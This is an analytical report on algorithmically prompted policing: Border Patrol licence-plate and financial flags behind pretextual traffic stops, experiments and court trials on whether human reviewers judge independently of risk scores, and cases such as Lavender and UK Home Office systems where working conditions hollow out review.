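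Three deputies searched the truck for about 40 minutes. They found two children's car seats, a hard hat, some work equipment and an overnight bag, but nothing illegal. Babb returned Schott's licence after more than an hour. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," he told Schott. He gave him a written warning marked "No Search".

The county's own figures are somewhat better than Babb's roadside estimate. In 2022 the sheriff's office reported 536 searches during traffic stops and found contraband in 115 of them, or about 21%. The true share may be lower, because the lawyers believe that deputies sometimes fail to report searches that find nothing. This is plausible, given the slip marked "No Search" after a 40-minute search. But neither figure measures how accurate the Border Patrol's flags are, because both cover searches of every kind and leave out flagged drivers whom deputies questioned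 and let go. Fruitless searches are also common without a tip. Across Texas in 2022, police made 379,680 searches during stops and found contraband less than half the time, according to the Institute for Justice's *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*.

### "Whisper" stops

Officers call a stop like Schott's a "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stop. A federal agent passes on a tip, and a local officer pulls the car over for speeding, tinted windows or an air freshener hanging from the mirror. The officer gives the traffic offence as the reason, which hides the tip from the driver and keeps it out of any later court case. Lawyers call the wider practice parallel construction, in which investigators present a second explanation of how they found the evidence to avoid disclosing the first.

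Babb testified that he typically writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which acknowledges a tip from another agency without revealing who sent it or why. Former officials told AP that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges rather than disclose details of its hidden cameras. When AP asked local governments in Arizona and Texas for records, CBP staff told them to withhold documents. The agency argued in Texas that disclosure would help people avoid detection and endanger officers. That is a fair reason to keep camera locations secret, since smugglers could drive around them, but a much weaker reason to hide from a judge that a travel pattern prompted the stop. An officer could admit that without saying where any camera was.

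The US Supreme Court lets police use a traffic violation to investigate something else, provided they have a basis for believing the violation took place, as the Institute for Justice explains. They need further grounds to prolong the stop or search the car. A judge can therefore examine whether a truck crossed a line on the road without learning why a deputy was waiting for it.

The concealment misled even Schott's own lawyers, whose complaint dismissed Babb's remark about tracking as false. The federal tip emerged only through testimony and documents in the lawsuit, including messages from the Northwest Highway group that Babb had deleted from his phone and the lawyers recovered. Christie Hebert, one of those lawyers, told AP that they had taken on a clear case of an unconstitutional stop and found "a system of mass surveillance".

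### A verdict and a dropped case

On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable. Schott's lawyers, in the Institute for Justice's *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), and Koithan (2026), in *Federal jury finds Bexar County Sheriff's Flock surveillance-powered traffic stops unconstitutional*, described the verdict in broad terms. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) gives a narrower account, in which the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom.

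If Putman is right, the verdict does not settle whether the Border Patrol may flag drivers by their routes. Schott sued the county, its sheriff and two deputies, but none of the federal agents who watched him. A department that wanted to keep accepting tips could tell its deputies to wait for a real violation, which most motorists will eventually commit on a long drive.

In February 2025, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving to the border city of Brownsville for a small company that carries furniture, clothes and other belongings to families in Mexico. A police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped him for doing 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had requested the stop and suggested that his pickup and trailer might contain contraband. Officers used plate-reader data to question him about his route. He agreed to a search, which found no contraband, but he was carrying thousands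 of dollars in cash, and the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering and organised crime.

Gutierrez Lugo's employer, Luis Barrios, said the money came from customers in Latino communities who usually pay in cash. Prosecutors never charged Gutierrez Lugo and eventually dropped their attempt to confiscate the cash, vehicle and trailer. Barrios estimates he spent $20,000 on lawyers to clear his driver's name and recover the trailer. If Gutierrez Lugo was speeding, the argument that won Schott his verdict would not have helped him, even though the search found no more contraband than Schott's and had worse consequences.

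The arrest also shows how a flag can keep a person under suspicion even after a search fails to support the original reason for it. The tip concerned contraband. When the officers found none, they treated the cash as a new reason to suspect the man, whom they were searching only because of the tip.

### How often the flags are right

A former Border Patrol agent who worked on the licence-plate programme in California told AP that it had an 85% success rate in finding contraband once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. Another former official, from a different sector, knew of no successful interdiction based solely on plate patterns.

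Both men could be telling the truth. The agent in California was describing patterns he had learned to recognise, so his 85% may refer to cars he had picked out himself rather than to everything the software flagged. The other official was talking about patterns alone, so his claim would not cover a stop that also relied on an informant or a known smuggler's name.

An 85% success rate for the software by itself would be remarkable. If one driver in 1,000 on a road carried contraband and the system detected half of them, it could reach 85% only by wrongly flagging no more than about nine in every 100,000 of the other drivers. An experienced agent who discarded most of the flags might get close to 85%, but much of the credit would then belong to the agent. Another former official compared the programme to what agents had always done in the field, which was to develop a hunch about a route,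 find a legal reason to stop the car and question the driver.

CBP says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework" and within the Constitution. It adds that the law allows the Border Patrol to operate anywhere in the United States, and it declines to discuss operations for national security reasons. The statement gives no count of flags, searches or finds, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether the 85% is typical or comes from one man's best year.

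### Financial records

Tips now come from more than travel patterns. Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*, identified two Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, one in the Spokane sector near Canada and one in the Laredo sector near Mexico. The teams analyse people's financial activity along with other data and pass what they find to local police.

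In May 2026 a Montana highway patrol sergeant stopped Kyle William Olson on Interstate 90 and told him his number plate was partly obstructed. Officers charged him with driving under the influence, and Olson says the authorities later added a charge of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. During the criminal case he received a DHS document in which a Border Patrol agent, Matthew Phelps, explained how he had prompted the stop. Phelps wrote that he had found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*. He had also looked at Olson's earlier arrests. Phelps said he reviewed the databases himself, so it is unclear how much of the selection a computer did.

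Phelps's suspicion had some basis, since Olson had cannabis products in the car, which he says he was taking home to Wisconsin from the licensed farm in California where he works. But one hit is little evidence of how often the units are wrong, because the cases that become public aren't typical. Olson learned of the tip because the authorities charged him, and Schott because he sued. A driver who receives a warning and goes home can't find out that the Border Patrol had flagged the car.

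It is also unclear where the financial records come from. *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, published by the campaign group EPIC in October 2026, reports that CBP has refused to say how it acquired them. They may come from banks' reports of suspicious payments, data brokers or somewhere else, and different legal limits could apply to each source. The agency has confirmed that the teams exist. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns* quotes a CBP spokesperson describing their work as "intelligence-informed analysis".

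### The response in Congress

Four days after AP published its investigation, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the head of CBP. Markey (2025) called on the agency to stop using plate readers and predictive algorithms immediately and to answer a list of questions by 15 December. He asked whether CBP had tested the algorithms' accuracy before using them, how many flags had led to stops or arrests, and whether it counted those that later proved unjustified. Outsiders could use those numbers to begin estimating the programme's precision.

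Other Democrats raised similar objections, according to Tau and Burke's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). Representative Dan Goldman of New York wrote, "Driving isn't probable cause." Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that holiday travellers should not have to worry that their journeys might make them a target. House Democrats have since sent a letter questioning 12 companies that provide technology to DHS, though not about this programme in particular, as reported in Talking Points Memo's *A Group of House Dems Demand Answers From Tech Companies*.

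Congress as a whole has moved in the other direction. In 2025 its Republican majority allocated $450 million to Stonegarden grants over four years, up from $342 million in the previous four. CBP also expected to receive more than $2.7 billion for border surveillance systems, including money to add AI to the plate-reader programme. The programme has run under presidents of both parties.

### Early decisions and late ones

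Jake Laperruque, who works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, thinks machines take over police judgement in such stops. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026), he uses "synthetic suspicion" for situations in which AI creates the justification for police action. Some of his evidence is strong. An immigration officer testified in Oregon that a lead from ELITE, the Palantir tool, had determined where his team carried out a raid, and that he did not know what data the lead was based on.

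The Border Patrol's programme fits the description less well. People chose the camera sites, wrote the criteria, sent the tip, spotted or invented the traffic offence, and decided to search, but they knew very different things. Those who chose the sites and criteria were deciding about roads and patterns before Schott had set out, and they would never hear of him. The agents who asked for the stop knew his movements but had not spoken to him. Babb spoke to him and heard a full and innocent explanation of the trip, which he then described to his supervisor as "kinda broken up". He could say only that the federal agents had "a lot of toys" when describing the technology behind the tip.

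If Babb had written the warning and sent Schott on his way, the mistaken tip would have delayed Schott by only a few minutes. The officer at the roadside largely determines how much harm a wrong flag does, which is one reason the jury could hold the county liable without examining the earlier steps.

Decisions made before the stop determine which drivers come to an officer's attention, and they affect far more people than the officer's own decision does. Suppose an analyst changes the definition of a quick trip to the border from one night to two. Every driver who stays two nights then becomes a candidate for a stop, and the officer who receives the tip cannot know that the rule has changed.

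## Do people who review a flag judge for themselves?

A Border Patrol agent reviewing a flagged journey can dismiss the flag, and so can the deputy who stops the car. Research on how independently reviewers judge has mostly tested other groups, including army cadets, members of the public and judges deciding bail. Some experiments found that people follow a computer's mistaken advice, while others found that they largely ignore its advice. The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things.

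### What independent judgement would look like

A reviewer judges independently if she uses evidence other than the flag itself to tell right flags from wrong ones. Rejecting many flags is not enough, because a reviewer who tossed a coin over each one would also reject many, independently of the computer but without judging them.

Suppose a system produces 200 flags, of which 50 are right, a precision of 25%. Three reviewers each look at all 200 and reject 80. Anna rejects flags at random, including 20 right ones and 60 wrong ones. Ben reads the files and rejects 5 right flags and 75 wrong ones. Carl also reads the files, but he relies on a mistaken idea of what a smuggler looks like and rejects 35 right flags and 45 wrong ones.

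| | No review | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right flags rejected | 0 | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Wrong flags rejected | 0 | 60 of 150 | 75 of 150 | 45 of 150 |
| Flags left | 200 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Precision of the flags left | 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Total errors (wrong flags kept plus right flags rejected) | 150 | 110 | 80 | 140 |

Anna, Ben and Carl each override 40% of flags, so an agency that counted only overrides could not tell them apart. They differ in whether they reject wrong flags more often than right ones. Anna rejects 40% of each kind. Ben rejects 50% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, and only his review raises precision. Carl judges for himself, but the flags he keeps are less reliable overall than the full set he reviewed.

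The last row of the table can be misleading. Even Carl reduces the total number of errors, because most of the flags are wrong, so almost any rejection is likely to be correct. Errors can fall after human review because the reviewers can tell right flags from wrong ones, or only because they let more people go.

Applying this test requires knowing whether each flag was right, including the rejected ones. German officials rejected more than half of the passenger-data hits they reviewed, but without a check on the rejected hits, nobody can say whether the officials worked like Ben or like Anna.

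The test also assumes that acting on an accurate flag helps. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, point out that a risk score estimates what a person will do if nobody intervenes, not whether intervening would help. Some people will offend whatever the authorities do, and for others the intervention makes things worse. A reviewer may therefore have a good reason to reject an accurate flag.

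### Wrong advice about aircraft

Security researchers have used a simple task to test how much people rely on a computer. A person looks at a picture of an aircraft, decides whether it is friendly or hostile, receives advice and can then change the answer.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. After five practice rounds, each person was tested on ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds to look at each. In most rounds, a team member then offered advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

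People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about as much as they should.

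Their data only partly support this. They counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so the curve shows how much people relied on the advice rather than how often they were wrong to do so. The participants also found the task hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing may be wise to take advice from a well-tested system. Few participants were near the top of the knowledge scale, as only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

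Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) came closer to testing judgement in a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. This time they looked separately at the easier rounds with AI advice. In those rounds, people could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide, so anyone who switched to a wrong answer was following the algorithm against visible evidence, which is automation bias in the strict sense.

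The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected right advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public.

These percentages probably understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI's advice was right. The number of rounds in the comparison (516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the public) is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, right or wrong. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model estimates that the cadets gave in 8.3% of the time and young members of the public 18.2% of the time, so the cadets still did much better.

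The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues counted right advice as rejected whenever a person kept the original answer. If the totals include every easier round with AI advice, many of these people had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change their answer. The 44.4% would then be a poor measure of how often cadets refuse good advice, which would undermine the researchers' conclusion that people discount right advice more readily than they accept wrong advice.

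The study's best-supported result is that the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% of practice answers correct against 52% for the public, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which is hard to reconcile with the curve from the earlier survey. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

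The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made no real difference to the public. The researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description was no guide to whether the advice was right, although they regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-founded trust. In an agency where a supplier writes the description, relying on it in this way could mislead a reviewer.

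The result may not apply to serving officers for other reasons too. The cadets were students of about 22 who earned a little course credit for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on their answers. Fewer than half of those invited took part. The members of the public came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before chatbots were in common use. One of the three researchers works at West Point.

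Both kinds of error occur when lives are at stake. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to faults in the automated system for telling friend from enemy, and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. These cases show that simply telling crews to trust the computer less could also lead to deaths, but they can't show which error is more common.

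### Judges and risk scores

Judges deciding bail offer a better test in one respect, because their decisions have real consequences. Many US courts give them the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, based on age and eight facts about the defendant's criminal history. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation either to release the defendant on a promise to return or to require cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to leave jail.

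Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, reported the first results of a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff numbered cases as they came in and gave the judge the PSA printout only when the number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's work, family or record. The judge could therefore check the recommendation against other evidence.

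The printout made almost no difference to how many people had to pay bail. The judge released 705 of 943 people without cash bail when there was no printout, and 705 of 948 when there was one.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations. They matched in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation and about 75.5% when the judge had. The judge and the formula therefore often reached the same answer separately, and obedience does not explain most of the agreement. Seeing the recommendation changed roughly one decision in 18. It seems to have altered which people had to pay cash bail rather than how many.

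When the printout recommended cash bail, the judge still released the person without it 48% of the time. This counts against Froude's view that independent review is a myth. The judge had seen the printout, but usually made the decision he or she would probably have made without it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference between the judge's error rates with and without the PSA printout. These errors are difficult to measure because nobody can observe what a defendant who had to pay would have done if the judge had released him without paying. Random assignment partly solves this problem. The two groups of defendants were alike at the start, so about the same share of each would have offended if the judge had released everyone. If more of the released people offended in one group, the judge must have missed more offenders there. The researchers used this reasoning to compare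 the error rates.

They also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the PSA. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, the court would have made significantly more errors than the judge did, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

The judge's lower error rate may reflect discernment or just greater leniency, and comparing error rates can't separate the two. Anna's rejections also reduced the number of errors, even though they were random. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, whereas the judge demanded it from about 25%. In the trial's first results, only about 6% of defendants were found to have committed a new violent crime, so on that measure almost any reviewer who released more people would have made fewer errors than the PSA.

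All the decisions in the data came from one judge. A different judge could have relied on the printout more heavily or disregarded it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) tries to address this limitation by simulating what might have happened with several judges.

Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases from a larger trial in four Utah counties. Utah's judges made their first decision without a hearing. They logged in to an online system and read only the charges, the arresting officer's statement and any criminal record they chose to look up. This is more like an analyst's review of a flag than a courtroom hearing is.

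| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| How judges decided | At a hearing | From papers |
| Agreement with the PSA when judges had not seen it | about 70% | about 42% |
| Agreement with the PSA when they had | about 75.5% | about 48% |
| When they disagreed, judges were mostly | more lenient | harsher |

Utah's judges demanded cash bail against the PSA's recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they had not seen the PSA, and in 46.1% when they had. Even after seeing it, they overrode about seven in ten recommendations to release. The effect of seeing the PSA, around six percentage points, was close to that in Wisconsin. In both places, the judges' decisions moved slightly towards the PSA's recommendations, but the judges otherwise kept to their own level of severity.

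In Utah, the formula was more lenient than the people who reviewed its recommendations, and their review meant that more people had to pay to get out of jail. This is a counterexample to the common assumption that human review protects people from harsh algorithmic decisions.

The Utah figures are weak evidence that judges may have noticed something the PSA's formula missed. Among people whom the PSA recommended releasing, and whose judges had not seen it, 14.0% of those who had to pay cash bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those who did not. Still, most of the people the judges were harsher on were not rearrested. Imai and colleagues warn that such raw comparisons can't show whether the judges were right. Some of the people who had to pay will have spent part of the two years in jail, where they had less opportunity to commit new crimes.

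### Whose overrides help?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts. They concluded that the scores have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They selected the studies through targeted searches rather than a systematic one, and nearly all the research comes from the United States. They also say that judges who saw the PSA in Dane County followed it 70% of the time, but Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts give about 75.5%, a small difference that does not change the review's conclusion.

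Their explanation of what a human reviewer might add is also useful outside the courts. An algorithm uses only recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions. A judge also sees unrecorded facts, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, but is influenced by noise too, including the defendant's manner and the judge's own fatigue. An override therefore improves or worsens a decision depending on whether it rests on useful unrecorded facts or on noise.

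A study by Angelova and colleagues (2025), which the review describes, separated the two. It used the random assignment of cases to 62 judges. A minority of the judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. They were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict how someone will behave before trial. The judges who did better resemble Ben and the others resemble Carl, a difference that an average across all 62 would have hidden.

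The sample is small, and an agency cannot use the result to identify in advance which of its staff have good judgement. But the result suggests that the agency could find out by recording each reviewer's overrides and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

Overrides can also reflect prejudice. In Virginia, judges received a score meant to help them divert low-risk offenders from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that an offender's age, employment, marital status and race all predicted when judges departed from the recommendation. Only race was associated with harsher sentences, with Black offenders receiving longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest bias against an out-group as a possible cause.

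If a judge accepts a score only when it fits an existing suspicion, the score will make some of the judge's prejudices seem more authoritative without correcting the others. Experiments in which judges and jurors read invented cases have found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The deputy who stopped Alek Schott after a tip, and then treated Schott's innocent explanation as suspicious, fits this pattern.

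People who work without an algorithm are not a reliable standard either. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), also in the review, found that judges released defendants with an estimated 75% risk of misconduct at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges at reducing crime, apparently because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency from case to case.

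### Why the results differ

Studies of automation bias seem to conflict partly because they test very different people. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared experiments in which people analysed data with help from AI. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked them, for instance, to predict whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly and face no consequences for wrong answers. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Studies that did find bias among experts doing such tasks reported much weaker effects.

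This favours expertise as an explanation, but the experts also cared more about the outcome, and a comparison between studies can't show which of the two explains the result. West Point cadets and online workers differ in both expertise and concern for the outcome, and so do judges and students playing judges.

Reviewers also need a way to check the answer. In the aircraft task, people could compare the wings with a guide. A border officer who doubts a face match can compare the photograph with the traveller. Nobody can check a prediction this way, because the event has not happened yet and much of what will decide it is missing from the data. Ziadeh and Knoche found that most studies reporting automation bias used tasks of this kind.

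Even when checking is possible, people do less of it if it takes more effort. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. An agency can make checking easier through workload and software design, but reviewers still can't check a prediction about something that hasn't happened yet.

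Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Relying on an accurate system is reasonable up to a point. If a number-plate reader is right 999 times in 1,000, checking every match is mostly wasted effort, and a busy officer will stop checking, even for the one driver whose plate the camera misread.

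By contrast, people can also tend to agree with advice that is poor. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 laypeople to decide whether to grant parole, using profiles based on real criminal records. The researchers made the AI's advice useless by setting it to be right exactly half the time. Participants agreed with it in about 59% of cases.

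Participants agreed with the advice more often than the 50% or so expected by chance if they had ignored it, so it had some influence on them. But about 60% of their decisions were correct without the advice and about 59% with it, a difference well within chance. Following advice that is right half the time corrects some mistakes and causes others. The participants also had little accuracy to lose, and a skilled reviewer who gave the same weight to useless advice would lose more.

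Laboratory studies that used more informative scores suggest the same conclusion as the trials with judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report one in which people changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), people who received the advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. They failed to use some of the useful information in its score and would have predicted better by deferring to it more. Discussions that consider only automation bias can overlook this error.

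Stevenson and Doleac found that the score's influence on sentences in Virginia fell over time, which is evidence against the idea that people become more dependent on a tool as they gain experience with it. Judges may have lost interest in the score or learned its weaknesses, and these explanations would have quite different implications for the quality of their decisions.

### Border and intelligence analysts

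None of these experiments tested the people who review flags at a border agency or an intelligence service. These reviewers' work differs from the experimental tasks in ways that could make them more or less likely than the participants to judge for themselves.

The most important difference is how rarely their flags are right. The aircraft advice was right about half the time. In the worked example in Section 2, only one flag in 557 was right, so an analyst could dismiss every flag and almost always be correct. The danger in such a job may well be that analysts dismiss flags out of habit, rather than that they obey them, and we can't learn how quickly this habit sets in from experiments with much better advice. Face and number-plate matching pose the opposite problem if their matches are usually right. Staff at an agency that uses both kinds of system could dismiss flags from one and accept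 flags from the other, both without much thought.

Analysts may also learn less from their mistakes than participants in the aircraft task, who received immediate feedback in the practice rounds, or judges, who may eventually hear that someone they released has been arrested again. A Border Patrol analyst who dismisses a flag will probably never find out whether the car was carrying drugs, and one who passes it on may hear only about the searches that succeeded. This makes it hard for even an experienced analyst to develop judgement.

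In the experiments, each reviewer saw the case and the advice together. The Border Patrol's programme divides the work between an analyst and a deputy, and either could reasonably assume that the other has done the checking. Because the experiments tested people individually, they cannot measure the effect of that assumption.

The aircraft experiments also tested only how people respond to advice they receive. Kahn and colleagues note that they could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. Such errors may be the more serious kind for agents who rely on the automated border towers.

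Serving security staff are difficult to recruit for studies. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a Dutch study of trust in predictive policing, used 12 retired police officers because serving officers were hesitant to take part during the debate over the EU's AI Act. The volunteers were between 65 and 70, and most had held fairly senior posts. They may have understood police work very well, but twelve retired officers can't show how a serving force behaves on duty.

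An agency could test its own analysts without publishing anything secret. It could mix some unflagged journeys into a reviewer's queue, then copy Dane County's method by withholding the computer's flag from a random half of the cases. Comparing the analysts' choices with and without the flag would show how much it influenced them and how far they relied on the evidence in the file. To learn whether that influence was good or bad, the agency would also have to investigate a sample of the journeys they had dismissed.

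## Which working conditions make human review real or empty?

In the aircraft experiments, researchers decided how long people could look at each picture, and nobody suffered for disagreeing with the computer. In an agency, managers determine how long analysts have and what happens when they disagree, sometimes without meaning to. A good analyst can't use her judgement on a file she has only seconds to read, and she may stop using it if she has to type for ten minutes every time she disagrees.

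*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) lists four requirements for effective oversight, taken from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer must know enough about the system and the consequences of intervening, and have the power to change the result. She must be in control of her own actions, which fatigue or threats can prevent. She must also want to do the job properly, and poor working conditions can weaken that motivation. An employer influences all of this through how much time it allows for each case, what information it supplies besides the flag, how much effort it requires from reviewers who disagree with the flag, and how it treats those who turn out to be wrong.

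### Twenty seconds for a target

Lavender is a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in the magazine +972 in April 2024, citing unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), these officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets.

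Longreads' *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024) summarises Abraham's account of the human review. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's target lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone. One source said staff were often only a "rubber stamp", and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

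The army disputes this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes its statement that this is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports the army's claim that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris also reports the views of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who support the army. They say such tools are only "a very preliminary" part of targeting, and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyse the recommendations afterwards in a "target room".

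The army's statement sets out what analysts must do, so it could be accurate even if, as Abraham's sources said, they spent only 20 seconds on a review in practice. The target room is harder to reconcile with the sources' account, in which the 20 seconds came just before someone authorised the strike. Practice may have varied over time, since Abraham's claims concern the early part of the war. It may also have varied by target, since his sources said most of the people on the list were of low importance, and analysts may have reviewed senior commanders more fully. Fortune could not verify the sources' accounts, but The Conversation cites an earlier Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source said that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Establishing how long the reviews took would require the army's logs.

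A long list puts reviewers under time pressure. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours, roughly a week's work for five people. At an hour each, they would take a team of 50 more than four months. The Israeli army (IDF) says it uses data tools because it has a vast amount of intelligence to process, but if a tool produces targets faster than people can examine them, the backlog moves to the reviewers.

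More time would not have helped if officers spent it only confirming that each target was male. Abraham's sources said that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate in identifying militants. If that means one listed person in ten was not a militant, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 such people, and the check would remove only any women among them. Finding a mistake might not have improved later lists either, since *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

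### Seeing a mistake without being able to correct it

On 2 October 2024, the Home Office, the British interior ministry, replaced its border information system with Helios. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected inaccurate records in real time. Helios users could not amend records and had to report mistakes to whoever owned the original data.

The Home Office had set up no dedicated way to report an inaccurate record. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, reports that managers told staff not to include personal information when reporting an inaccuracy. This made it virtually impossible to tell whose record was wrong. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the records. The Home Office acknowledged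 that other staff may not have reported mistakes because they did not know how. It introduced a temporary reporting system in October 2025, more than a year after the launch.

The ICO found that inaccurate records had led to people being wrongly detained for additional checks. An officer who realised that a traveller was not a threat could presumably let that person through, but the record would remain, and another officer could stop the same traveller on the next trip. The first officer's review would be genuine but would not prevent the second mistake.

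The deputy who stopped Alek Schott in Texas could have let him go but did not know why the Border Patrol had flagged him. The British officers could see that a record was wrong but could not change it. Review can fail for either reason, and training reviewers to be more sceptical would solve neither problem.

### When rejecting takes longer than accepting

The Home Office also uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends the next case or action for immigration staff to consider. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over releasing documents about the tool, the Home Office says that IPIC applies written rules and is not a trained model. Staff can accept or reject each recommendation.

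Rejecting a recommendation reportedly takes more work than accepting one. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that, according to the tool's training manuals, officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. Lawyers who supported a complaint to the regulator by the campaign group Privacy International said that officials sometimes accepted recommendations without giving any reasons.

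Suppose a caseworker receives 60 recommendations a day and thinks 15 of them are wrong. If accepting takes one minute and rejecting takes five, she needs two hours to follow her own judgement and one hour to accept them all. Any such difference gives a tired caseworker a reason to accept a recommendation she doubts. In an experiment mentioned in the previous section, people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correction took extra effort.

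The Home Office replies that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones. It also says that accepting a recommendation does not trigger any action, because staff must still enter the action in a separate casework system. The ICO accepted this description, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents and did not test how staff behave. Having no targets removes one kind of pressure, but accepting and rejecting still take different amounts of effort. The separate casework entry may give staff a second chance to think, or it may be routine typing after they have already decided.

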